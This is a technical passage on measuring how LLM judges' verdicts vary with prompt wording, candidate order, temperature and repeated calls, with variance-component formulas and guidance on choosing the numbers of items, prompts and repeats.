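*JudgeSense* counts malformed answers as disagreements, so low repeat agreement doesn't always mean that a judge's verdict changed. On relevance, 9.2% of Gemma-4-31B's answers were malformed and 9.6% of its repeats disagreed, so most of that disagreement probably comes from formatting. Anyone using this method should check the rate of malformed answers before attributing low agreement to randomness.

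### When a judge disagrees with itself

The 90% rule excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. The rule is useful because an unstable judge can show almost no wording effect. In one excluded combination, a hosted copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same coherence rating for 62.8% of the summaries under two wordings, and for 63.0% when the prompt was repeated unchanged. The effect of wording is only −0.002, but more than a third of the ratings change whether or not the wording does.

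Noise makes the measured effect smaller because it brings the probabilities under the two prompts closer together. Suppose the judge from the first example picked its answer at random on half its calls. Its probabilities of YES would change from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.70 and 0.55. Raw disagreement between the prompts would rise from 42% to 48%, but the effect would shrink from −0.09 to −0.0225.

Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same thing with Claude Haiku 4.5, a proprietary judge. Its coherence ratings agreed for 79% of items across wordings and 99.8% across repeats when they ran it through a direct connection. These figures fell to 56% and 68% when they used an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. The judge was less consistent across both wordings and repeats, yet the wording effect shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. An estimate made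 in one setup therefore may not hold in another, even for the same model.

The 90% threshold is a judgement call that the team made after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86% and completely hid the effect. The rule changes the averages because repeat agreement is used to calculate the effect. Without the rule, the average effect would be −0.158 instead of −0.181 on coherence and −0.039 instead of −0.034 on relevance, but the main conclusions would be the same. An evaluator with a single judge doesn't need a strict cut-off, but should report agreement across wordings, agreement across repeats, and the difference between them.

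### Why judges from the same vendor count for less

The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are from Alibaba. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so their scores may change with wording in similar ways. Results from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence about judges in general.

Bellibatlu and colleagues allow for this by clustering their standard errors by vendor. They then test whether the average effect is larger than 0.02, the smallest size they consider meaningful. Testing against zero would show little, because any difference between the probabilities makes the true effect negative. They chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, so it isn't a fully independent standard.

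When the judges were treated as independent, the effect was significantly larger than 0.02 on all four tasks. Clustering made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and the effect then remained significantly above 0.02 only on coherence and factuality. It fell just short of significance on preference and was far from significant on relevance.

Results from similar judges can be misleading. For an earlier version of the benchmark, the team tested three models, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. They withdrew that claim after the larger study, in which the effect on coherence ranged from −0.062 to −0.332 among the 19 judges whose repeats agreed often enough.

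Clustering matters for general claims such as "open-weight judges are sensitive to wording". But someone who will use only one judge needs a precise estimate for that judge, and the pooled average is a poor substitute.

### Separating wording, order and chance

In pairwise judging, the order of the candidates also affects the verdict, and its effect can depend on the wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separate these sources of disagreement in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They run each item with K prompts in both orders, making R calls for each combination, or 2KR calls per item. Each call has one of four outcomes: candidate 1, candidate 2, a tie or an invalid output.

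Let P(k,o) be the list of probabilities of these outcomes under prompt k and order o. P(k) is its average over the two orders, P(o) is its average over the prompts, and P̄ is its average over both. We write ‖x‖² for the sum of the squared entries of x.

| Component | Formula, averaged over prompts and orders | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 1 − ‖P(k,o)‖² | How often two identical calls disagree |
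| Prompt | ‖P(k) − P̄‖² | How much verdicts depend on wording once order is averaged out |
| Order | ‖P(o) − P̄‖² | How much verdicts depend on which candidate comes first |
| Interaction | ‖P(k,o) − P(k) − P(o) + P̄‖² | How much the effect of order differs between prompts |

The four components add up to 1 − ‖P̄‖², the chance that two calls disagree when each call's prompt and order are drawn at random.

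Averaging over candidate order can hide an interaction between prompt wording and order. Suppose one prompt leads the judge to favour whichever candidate comes first, and another leads it to favour the second. Averaged over both orders, each prompt gives a 50/50 split, so the prompt component is zero. But the wording still strongly affects the results for anyone who shows each pair in only one order.

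In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and no effect of order, the call component is 0.33 and the prompt component is 0.045. The *JudgeSense* effect for the same item was 0.09, ignoring the sign. This is twice the prompt component because two randomly drawn calls share the same prompt half the time. With K prompts, the *JudgeSense* effect is K/(K − 1) times the prompt component. For pairwise tasks, the *JudgeSense* measure uses only one order, so it also includes the interaction.

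### Why a few calls per prompt inflate the estimate

The evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities and has to estimate them from a few calls. Even two identical prompts will usually produce slightly different frequencies. If a judge is equally likely to choose either candidate on an item under both prompts, four calls might give three votes for candidate 1 under one prompt and one under the other. Putting these frequencies straight into the formula treats this chance difference as an effect of wording.

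On average, this raises the estimate of the prompt component by

(K − 1)U_call / (2KR),

where U_call is the call component. With six prompts, four calls per prompt and order, and a U_call of 0.35, the bias is 5 × 0.35 / 48, or about 0.036. Adding prompts doesn't reduce it, because (K − 1)/K only gets closer to 1. Doubling the number of calls halves it.

A judge that labels or rates one text at a time has no candidate order, so the bias is (K − 1)U_call / (KR). With the same numbers, the bias would be about 0.073.

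An evaluator can correct the estimate for each item as follows:

1. Calculate how often each verdict occurs for each prompt and order.
2. Average over the two orders, and calculate the prompt component from these frequencies.
3. For each prompt and order, calculate the share of pairs of calls that disagree, and average these shares to estimate U_call. Four calls give six pairs. If three calls chose candidate 1 and one chose candidate 2, three of the six pairs disagree, so the share is 0.5.
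4. Subtract (K − 1)U_call / (2KR) from the result of step 2.

The final figure is the average over items. Some items will have negative estimates, although the true component can't be negative. These should stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would bias it upwards again.

Feng and colleagues checked the correction by giving Qwen3.6-27B six copies of the same prompt under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per label and order, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. Evaluators can run the same check on their own analysis code.

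### A reversed ranking

The bias is larger for noisier judges, so it can change which judge appears more sensitive. Feng and colleagues ran three open-weight judges and a proprietary one on 50 items with six prompts, at temperature 1, with four calls for each combination of prompt and order. The results for the open-weight judges are below. The uncorrected figure for GPT-OSS-120B was calculated from its other components.

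| Judge | Call | Order | Prompt, uncorrected | Prompt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.191 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.015 | 0.110 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.007 | −0.001 |

Qwen looks more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma before the correction, but afterward Gemma's estimate is more than three times Qwen's. The corrected difference is 0.0125, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.021 for these particular items and prompts. A more conservative interval barely includes zero, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

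The six prompts had the same instructions and differed only in headings and separators, so this comparison tests the effect of layout. A second panel used 24 rewordings, with two calls for each combination of prompt and order. On items from LLMBar, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, Qwen had the highest uncorrected estimate of the five judges, at 0.072, but the lowest corrected one, at 0.0065. The corrected estimates for the other four ranged from 0.008 to 0.012, too close together to rank firmly.

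Most of Gemma-3-27B's disagreement came from the order of the candidates, so showing it each pair in both orders would improve its consistency more than rewriting the prompt. For Qwen and GPT-OSS, most of the disagreement came from chance.

### Why a lower temperature can raise the prompt effect

Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable. Feng and colleagues tested whether it also makes the judge less sensitive to wording, using Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with reasoning turned off. They used 40 items, 48 rewordings and both orders, with four calls for each combination.

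| Component | Qwen, temperature 1 | Qwen, 0.2 | Qwen, 0 | Gemma, 1 | Gemma, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.354 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Prompt, corrected | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.430 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.139 | 0.126 |
| Prompt, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.033 |

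At temperature zero, Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when nothing changed, but its prompt component was 4.8 times as large as at temperature 1 (95% interval 3.3 to 8.5). The uncorrected estimate did not show this increase because it was 0.055 at both temperatures. About 0.043 of that was bias at temperature 1, compared with almost none at temperature zero.

Lowering the temperature can widen the difference between prompts. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge chooses the first of two candidates 60% of the time under prompt A and 40% of the time under prompt B. A lower temperature makes the more likely choice under each prompt even more likely, so the 60% rises and the 40% falls.

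| Temperature | Candidate 1 under A | Candidate 1 under B | Prompt component | Call component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The prompt wording gives the judge a slight preference that is hard to see among the random variation at temperature 1 but determines every verdict at temperature 0. Across the two prompts, the judge still chooses each candidate half the time (0.50).

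More generally, if the log odds of the two choices at temperature 1 are a under one prompt and −a under the other, then at temperature T they are a/T and −a/T. As T falls, the prompt component, ½tanh²(a/2T), rises towards ½, and the call component, 1/[2cosh²(a/2T)], falls towards zero.

Lowering the temperature instead shrinks the *JudgeSense* effect when both prompts favour the same answer. In the first example, the judge answered YES with probability 0.9 under one prompt and 0.6 under the other. At temperature 0.2, these probabilities become almost 1 and 0.88, and the effect shrinks from −0.09 to about −0.01. At temperature zero, the judge always answers YES under both prompts and the effect disappears. Whether the average effect grows or shrinks depends on how many items the two prompts favour different answers for.

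When Qwen's temperature went from 1 to 0, the prompt component rose for 177 of 240 real items and fell for 55. For Gemma, it rose for 64 and fell for 12. The component also rose on average for 320 new items, and with 24 new prompts that used different layouts and forms of address. It rose on average even among 12 prompts that contained the same five sentences in different orders, so differences in word choice can't explain the increase.

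Letting a judge reason before it answers can have the opposite effect. In a separate test at a fixed temperature, reasoning raised Gemma-4-31B's call component from 0.013 to 0.093 and lowered its prompt component by about 0.01.

### What temperature zero fixes

Temperature zero removes random draws but not the small variations caused by batching. It also reduced total disagreement for both judges, so someone who runs each prompt once would see fewer differences between prompts. Qwen's agreement across prompts rose from 57% to 71%.

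Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the dependence on wording or order. At temperature zero, 98% of Qwen's remaining disagreement came from the prompt, the order and their interaction, and running the same prompt again would reveal almost none of it. An evaluator who uses temperature zero should therefore run one repeat to confirm that the setup is stable, then use most of the available calls for other prompts and the reverse order.

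Greater repeatability didn't clearly make the judges more accurate. Feng and colleagues had Qwen vote four times on each item, using two prompts with the candidates in both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raised the share of two-two splits from 19% to 39%. In nearly all the splits at temperature zero, Qwen had chosen whichever candidate came first in every call. The lower temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 points when splits counted as no decision and raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. The intervals for both changes included zero, although a later analysis of 240 items found a gain of 2.9 points with the coin toss.

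The evaluator should measure the prompt effect at the temperature the judge will use in practice, because a result at one temperature doesn't apply at another. The points above don't make temperature 1 the better choice.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Bellibatlu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest design for a pairwise task | 2 prompts × 2 calls = 4 calls per item | 2 prompts × 2 orders × 2 calls = 8 calls per item |
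| Effect of candidate order | Not measured separately | Measured separately |
| Two invalid outputs | Count as a disagreement | Count as an agreement |
| Noisy judge | Effect reported but not interpreted if repeat agreement is below 0.90 | Call component reported next to the prompt component |

The first method is enough for two prompts and a judge that labels one text at a time. It needs only two runs of each prompt, and the result is easy to explain. The second method is better for pairwise judging or for a larger set of prompts, but it needs more calls. Six prompts, each run four times in both orders, take 48 calls per item.

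Feng and colleagues tested how often each method detected the change caused by a lower temperature when both used 64 calls per item. The *JudgeSense* measure used 32 prompts in one order, and their own method used 16 prompts in both orders. Both methods detected Qwen's large change in almost every trial. Their method detected Gemma's smaller change in 96% of trials, compared with 72% for the *JudgeSense* measure.

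How invalid outputs are handled can matter as much as the formula. If a judge's answers to an item are always unreadable, the first method counts them as completely inconsistent and the second counts them as perfectly repeatable. Neither figure is useful without the invalid rate for each prompt.

Both methods remove the noise that inflates raw disagreement, but neither can show how sensitive a noisy judge would be to wording if its scores varied less between repeats. A small prompt effect with low repeat agreement means only that chance affects scores more than wording does in that setup.

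A third approach doesn't use repeats. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to a judge's ratings under an original prompt and three variants, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The model assumes that each text has one underlying quality, and estimates how each prompt turns that quality into a rating. The paper then measures the spread of estimated quality among texts with the same rating, and treats a variation of less than 10% in that spread across prompts as acceptable. On summary coherence, all four open-weight judges (two Qwen3 and two Llama 4) exceeded that limit, at 15% to 22%. The measure doesn't subtract the variation between identical runs, so some of this could be chance.

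None of these consistency measures uses gold labels, so a judge that answers YES to everything would get a perfect score from the first two methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that none of their judges came close to giving the same label every time, but an evaluator with a new judge should check for this.

The size of the prompt effect also doesn't determine how much precision or recall changes. Suppose a judge at temperature zero catches 60 of 100 violations under prompt A. Under prompt B, it misses 20 of those but catches 20 others. The effect on these items is −0.40, but recall stays at 0.60. Under prompt C, it catches the original 60 and 20 more. The effect is −0.20, and recall rises to 0.80.

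## Choosing the number of items, prompts and repeats

An evaluator who compares two judges has to split the budget between gold-labelled items, prompt variants and repeats. Two runs of each prompt are usually enough to compare average scores. After that, extra prompts or items usually reduce the error more than extra repeats.

### Four sources of error

Suppose two judges label the same items under the same prompts. The evaluator scores each verdict 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts judge B's score from judge A's. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy between the judges. With N items, K prompts and R calls per item and prompt, the variance of that average is

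item/N + prompt/K + item-by-prompt/(NK) + call/(NKR).

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Each component is itself a variance:

| Component | What it measures | What shrinks its term |
|---|---|---|
| Item | How much the gap between the judges differs from item to item | More items |
| Prompt | How much the average gap differs from prompt to prompt | More prompts |
| Item-by-prompt | How much a prompt changes the gap on particular items, beyond its average effect | More items or prompts |
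| Call | How much the gap on one item varies when nothing changes | More items, prompts or repeats |

A repeat shrinks only the call term, while a new item or prompt shrinks three of the four. (Feng and colleagues' prompt component describes verdicts on single items, so it overlaps with both the prompt and the item-by-prompt components here.)

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as a hard item or a confusing prompt. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the same point about two systems that the same judges score on the same items. The formula also works for a single judge's accuracy, but the components are then usually larger because nothing cancels.

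In an invented example, the item component is 0.15, the prompt component is 0.0009, and the other two are 0.05 each. The square root of 0.0009 is 0.03, so changing the prompt typically moves the gap by about three points. This is not extreme, since the English scores that Mikhailov and colleagues reported for 12 open-weight and proprietary judges varied by 7.6 points on average across three prompts. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, although part of it comes from chance and the figures are for single judges.

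With 500 items, one prompt and one call per item, the four terms are 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.0001 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.0014, which gives a standard error of 0.037. The table compares this design with four that use ten times as many calls. Its last column gives the minimum detectable effect, explained below.

| Items | Prompts | Calls per item and prompt | Total calls per judge | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
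|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.031 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.052 |

Running one prompt ten times barely reduces the standard error, because it only shrinks a term that was 7% of the variance. Using ten times as many items helps a little more, but the prompt term stays at 0.0009. Using ten prompts cuts the standard error almost in half. The best of these designs uses twice the items and five prompts, but it needs another 500 gold labels, which may cost far more than the calls.

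For a fixed number of calls per item, using more prompts always works at least as well as adding repeats. The call term depends only on the total number of calls, so ten prompts run once each reduce it as much as one prompt run ten times. The ten prompts also reduce the prompt and item-by-prompt terms.

This analysis assumes that the evaluator wants a result that holds for other acceptable wordings and treats the tested prompts as a random sample of them. If the claim is only about the tested prompts, the standard error no longer includes the prompt term. For one prompt and one call, it falls from 0.037 to 0.022, but the result doesn't show how the judges would compare under a different prompt.

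### Minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall below that threshold half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true difference, for a total of 2.8, raises the chance of detection to 80%.

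In the example, a team using one prompt and one call per item could reliably detect only gaps of 10.5 points or more. Using ten prompts would lower that minimum to 5.7 points. If a four-point gap would change the team's choice of judge, 500 items would be too few however many prompts it used, because the item term alone keeps the minimum at or above 4.8 points. A design with 1,000 items and 20 prompts would be just enough to detect a four-point gap.

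Published minimum detectable differences don't always use the same multiplier. Anand uses 1.96, so a true difference of the published size has only about a 50% chance of being detected. Multiplying Anand's figures by 1.43 gives the differences that have an 80% chance of being detected.

The multiplier of 2.8 also requires a precise estimate of the standard error. If most of the error comes from the prompts and the evaluator uses only ten, a multiplier of about 3.1 is more accurate. With three prompts, it would be above 5.

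### Rotating prompts when calls are expensive

An evaluator who can afford only one call per item can still use several prompts by giving each prompt an equal share of the items. With 500 items and ten prompts, each prompt gets 50 items. The variance is then

item/N + prompt/K + item-by-prompt/N + call/N,

which is 0.00059 in the example. The standard error is 0.024 and the minimum detectable effect 0.068, compared with 0.105 for one prompt at the same cost. Running every item under every prompt lowers it only to 0.057 and takes ten times as many calls.

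*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by rotating judges instead of prompts. It used a panel of five judges, including the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared ways of assigning five judge calls per question on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when one judge did all the scoring, 33% when a judge was drawn at random for each call, and 20% when the judges took turns. These results show how well rotation recovers the full panel's average, not whether it agrees with people.

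Both judges in a comparison must get the same prompt for the same item, and the evaluator should assign prompts at random within each gold label. However, 50 items are too few to score each prompt separately. An evaluator who also wants to know which prompts work badly, or how much scores change between prompts, needs the crossed design.

### Generalizability theory

The variance formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement developed to study how exam scores depend on the choice of raters, tasks and occasions. An analysis starts with a generalizability study, or G-study, which is a pilot that estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates in the formula to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

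Kishore works through both stages for language model ratings of learners' English. In the example, three models rate 120 written requests for more time on an assignment. Each model scores each request from 0 to 5, five times under each of four versions of the rubric. Kishore simulated all 7,200 ratings from variances chosen in advance.

The aim in this example is to tell good responses from bad ones, so variation between responses is the signal. Its component is 1.089. Four components change how the responses compare with one another:

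- Response-by-model, 0.154: the models disagree about which responses are better.
- Run-to-run variation, 0.108.
- Response-by-prompt-by-model, 0.072.
- Response-by-prompt, 0.052.

The generalizability coefficient is the signal divided by the signal plus the error. With one prompt, one model and one run, the error is the sum of the four error terms, 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. Averaging over five runs divides only the 0.108 term by five, which raises the coefficient to 0.78. The dependability coefficient is lower because it also counts differences in the average strictness of prompts and models as error. It is appropriate when the rating itself matters, for example with a pass mark.

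| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per response | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Measuring agreement only between repeated runs would have made the scores look much more reliable. For each combination of prompt and model, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.91 and 0.94 across the five runs, but those runs all share the peculiarities of the same prompt and model.

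If an evaluator has already chosen a judge, the results don't need to hold for other models, so disagreement between models doesn't count as error. Kishore's components then give a coefficient of 0.84 for one prompt and one run. Running that prompt five times raises the coefficient to 0.90, while running four prompts once each raises it to 0.96 with one fewer call.

These coefficients don't show how many items to use. In a comparison of two judges' average scores, variation between items is part of the error, and only adding items reduces it.

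### Estimates from real judges

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimated these components from real verdicts. Three judges, all used through hosted services, decided whether 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate were safe. Each judge evaluated every response eight times for each combination of five prompt variants and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

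Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance. Run-to-run variation and other unexplained differences made up 28%, and differences between items within a hazard category 18%. The effect of wording on particular items was about 4%, and the average effect of wording was smaller still. The study then projected the standard error of the overall safe rate for other designs:

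- Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each, still with one call per combination, would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost.
- Using all five prompts and eight calls per combination would cut it by only another 3%, for 120 times the original cost.
- Starting from the full design, five more repeats would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%, while twice as many items would reduce it by 39%.

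The small effect of wording may not carry over to other tasks. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe" and most items had unanimous verdicts, so few verdicts were close enough for a new wording to change them. The study also reports its prompt estimates as a lower bound, because generated paraphrases may be too alike.

A component's share of the variance of single verdicts can also be a misleading guide to its share of the variance of the average. In the invented example, the prompt component is only 0.4% of the total for a single verdict, but with 500 items and one prompt it makes up 64% of the variance of the average, because adding items shrinks the other components but not this one. The same study found this pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with no judge, where the prompts went to the models answering the questions. Wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance, but once all 200 questions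 had been used, designs with a single prompt stopped improving, while those with several prompts continued to improve.

More data can make a single-prompt result more misleading. The study used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 comparisons, the intervals included the average over all three judges and five prompts about 95% of the time, as they should. With 2,000, they included it only 78% of the time, because they were narrower but still centred on the result of one judge and prompt.

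Anand found the same pattern with judges in place of prompts, using about 350,000 ratings from nine proprietary judges. The main analysis used one rubric throughout, so it does not estimate the effect of wording. Some judges favoured particular systems, and adding items cannot average that out. On MT-Bench, raising the number of items from 30 to 80 lowered the minimum detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Anand also calculated how best to divide a fixed number of calls among items, judges and repeats, and one run per item and judge was always best. With 360 calls on MT-Bench, for example, the best split was 60 items and six judges.

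### The limit on what repeats can remove

Repeats can't reduce the error from the choice of items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this limit for code generation in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They gave 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode to 16 models under two prompts, with five runs each at temperature 0.3 for most models. They used LeetCode's own tests, not a language model judge, to check whether each solution passed.

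With one prompt, the variance of a model's score is

(problem + run/R) / N,

where "problem" is the variation in the model's chance of success from one problem to another. Even with unlimited runs, the variance can only fall by a factor of 1 + run/problem. The median for the 14 models with consistent settings was 1.34, which means that repeats could narrow a confidence interval by at most 14%. For the model with the most variable answers, the limit was 23%. Repeats had so little to remove because about 80% of problems gave the same result on all five runs.

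A judge's limit could be higher or lower, depending on its temperature and the number of close items. In the invented example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by less than 4% with one prompt and by about 1% with ten.

Zhou and colleagues also show that counting repeats as new items gives intervals of the wrong width. Treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

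Repeats are mainly worth running when an evaluator wants to know whether a software update has changed a judge's average score on a fixed test set with a fixed prompt. Because the items and prompt are fixed, only variation between repeated calls contributes to the standard error. For a score with a call variance of 0.05, ten runs on 500 items instead of one reduce the standard error from 0.010 to 0.003.

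Repeats are also more worthwhile when items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for their benchmark, a second run is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs of an existing one, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88 runs. Expert gold labels can easily cost that much more than a call to a local judge. But the calculation compares repeats only with new problems. If the evaluator can write another equivalent prompt, running it on the existing items costs the same as a repeat and reduces the error more.

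### Precision, recall and F1

The variance formula applies directly to accuracy, which is an average over all items. Recall averages over only the positive items, so N is the number of positives. If 100 of the 500 items are violations and the variance components stay the same, the minimum detectable effect for recall with ten prompts is 0.115, twice the figure for accuracy. Anyone who cares mainly about recall should plan around the number of positive items.

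F1 is not an average over items. Suppose a judge has 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives on one half of a test set, for an F1 of 0.80. On the other half, the counts are 5, 15 and 5, for an F1 of 0.33. The average of the two is 0.57, but the F1 for the whole set is 90/130, or 0.69. Precision has the same problem, because its denominator is the number of items the judge flags rather than the number of items in the set.

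The bootstrap avoids the need for a formula. To plan a comparison of two judges' F1 scores from pilot data:

1. Calculate the difference in F1 under each prompt, and average over the prompts.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of whole items from the pilot, with as many items as the main study will have.
3. Recalculate the average difference, and repeat the draw about 2,000 times. The variance of the results is the error from the choice of items.
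4. Take the variance of the differences between prompts from step 1, divide it by the number of prompts planned, and add it to the result of step 3.
5. Take the square root to get the standard error, and multiply it by 2.8.

Steps 3 and 4 both include some item-by-prompt and call variation, so the method slightly overestimates the standard error. For accuracy in the invented example with ten prompts, it gives 0.021 instead of 0.020. If the main study will have a fixed number of positive items, the evaluator should draw positives and negatives separately.

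Leaving out step 4 is a more serious error. Anand found that intervals from resampling items alone were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, compared with intervals that also allowed for the choice of judge. Ignoring the choice of prompt also makes intervals too narrow, though by a different factor.

### Why three or four prompts are too few

An evaluator with four prompts has only four scores for estimating the variation between prompts. The table shows what the true standard deviation could be if the observed one is three points. The calculation assumes that prompt effects follow a normal distribution and ignores noise from items and calls.

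| Prompts tested | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 18.9 points |
| 4 | 1.7 to 11.2 points |
| 6 | 1.9 to 7.4 points |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 points |
| 20 | 2.3 to 4.4 points |

Four prompts are too few to tell whether a judge is barely sensitive to wording or gives scores that are nearly useless unless the prompt is known. With four simulated prompts, Kishore estimated the variance between prompts at 0.053, with a similarly wide interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

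*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* accepts three prompts as a minimum, because with three prompts the estimates in its simulations were less than 4% too high on average. The two recommendations don't conflict, because an estimate can be right on average over 1,000 simulations and still be far off in any one of them, and an evaluator runs only one pilot.

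Real prompt effects may also not follow a normal distribution. Mikhailov and colleagues found that some judges scored well under one prompt and gave mostly invalid outputs under another. If one acceptable wording in ten breaks a judge like this, three prompts have a 27% chance of including at least one such wording, and ten have a 65% chance.

### Running a pilot

Components from another study are a poor substitute for a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error* simulated a precise model and a noisier one, and predictions of one model's error from the other's components were off by 55% to 154%. The predictions still identified the most useful change to the design about nine times in ten. The components also depend on whether the judge gives ratings or pairwise choices, so the pilot should use the same format as the main study.

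A pilot for comparing two open-weight judges could go as follows:

1. Freeze about ten equivalent prompts, the parser and the rule for invalid outputs.
2. Draw about 200 gold-labelled items at random from the kind of material the main study will use.
3. Run both judges on every item under every prompt, twice, at the temperature they will use in practice. This takes 4,000 calls per judge.
4. Check that the second run produced new answers. In Anand's study, a service between the researcher and the judges at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of repeats.
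5. Score each verdict, subtract one judge's score from the other's, and calculate the four components.
6. Put the components into the variance formula for every design the budget allows. Choose the cheapest one that can detect the smallest difference that would affect the decision.

The calculation in step 5 starts by averaging the two runs, which gives a table with one value for each item and prompt.

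- Call: half the average squared difference between the two runs.
- Remainder: subtract the item's average and the prompt's average from each value in the table, and add back the overall average. Square the results, add them up, and divide by (N − 1)(K − 1).
- Item-by-prompt: the remainder minus half the call component.
- Prompt: the variance of the prompt averages minus remainder/N.
- Item: the variance of the item averages minus remainder/K.

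For example, if the averages for the ten prompts have a variance of 0.0013 and the remainder is 0.075, the prompt component is 0.0013 − 0.075/200, or about 0.0009. The estimate of a small component can be negative by chance, and can safely be treated as zero for planning. Kishore gives code for the statistical package lme4, which produces the same estimates from complete data and also handles missing values.

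Both runs are necessary because an evaluator with one result per cell cannot separate an interaction from noise, as explained in *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab.

Smaller pilots can still identify the largest source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error* used a subset of one of its datasets, with 30 items and three prompts, to predict the variance of the full design. The prediction was within 6% for pairwise choices and 26% too low for ratings, and the subset ranked the main components correctly in both cases. But 30 items are too few to measure a modest prompt effect. In the invented example, chance would move each prompt's average by about five points with 30 items, even with two runs, enough to hide a true spread of three points. With 200 items, chance would move it by about two points.

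Even with ten prompts, the estimate of the prompt component is uncertain, so the evaluator should repeat step 6 with a larger value. If the true standard deviation between prompts were 5.5 points instead of 3, the minimum detectable effect for 500 items and ten prompts would be 0.070 instead of 0.057.

The pilot's verdicts can count towards the main study if the prompts and settings stay the same and the evaluator chose the final design from the variance components alone. Adding items only until one judge performs better than another would bias the comparison.

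After two runs of each prompt, the evaluator should calculate the call term, call/(NKR), as a share of the total variance. If the share is below 10%, more repeats aren't worthwhile, because even removing the call term would narrow the interval by at most about 5%. If it is above 10%, the evaluator should add new prompts for as long as they can write equivalent ones, and only then add repeats, stopping once the share falls below 10%.

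## Deciding whether two judges or systems differ

If two judges have scored the same items under the same prompts, an evaluator can compare them within each prompt. The evaluator should report the difference under every prompt as well as the average difference, because the average can hide a prompt that reverses the result. The appropriate width of the interval around the average depends on whether the claim covers only the tested prompts or also other acceptable wordings.

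### Comparing two judges across prompts

The calculation follows the planning method in "Choosing the number of items, prompts and repeats", but uses the full data. The evaluator subtracts judge B's score from judge A's under each prompt, averages the differences, and bootstraps whole items to estimate the standard error from the choice of items. If there are repeats, each judge's score under a prompt is the average over its runs. Each item in a bootstrap sample keeps all its verdicts, so with two judges, eight prompts and two runs, it has 32.

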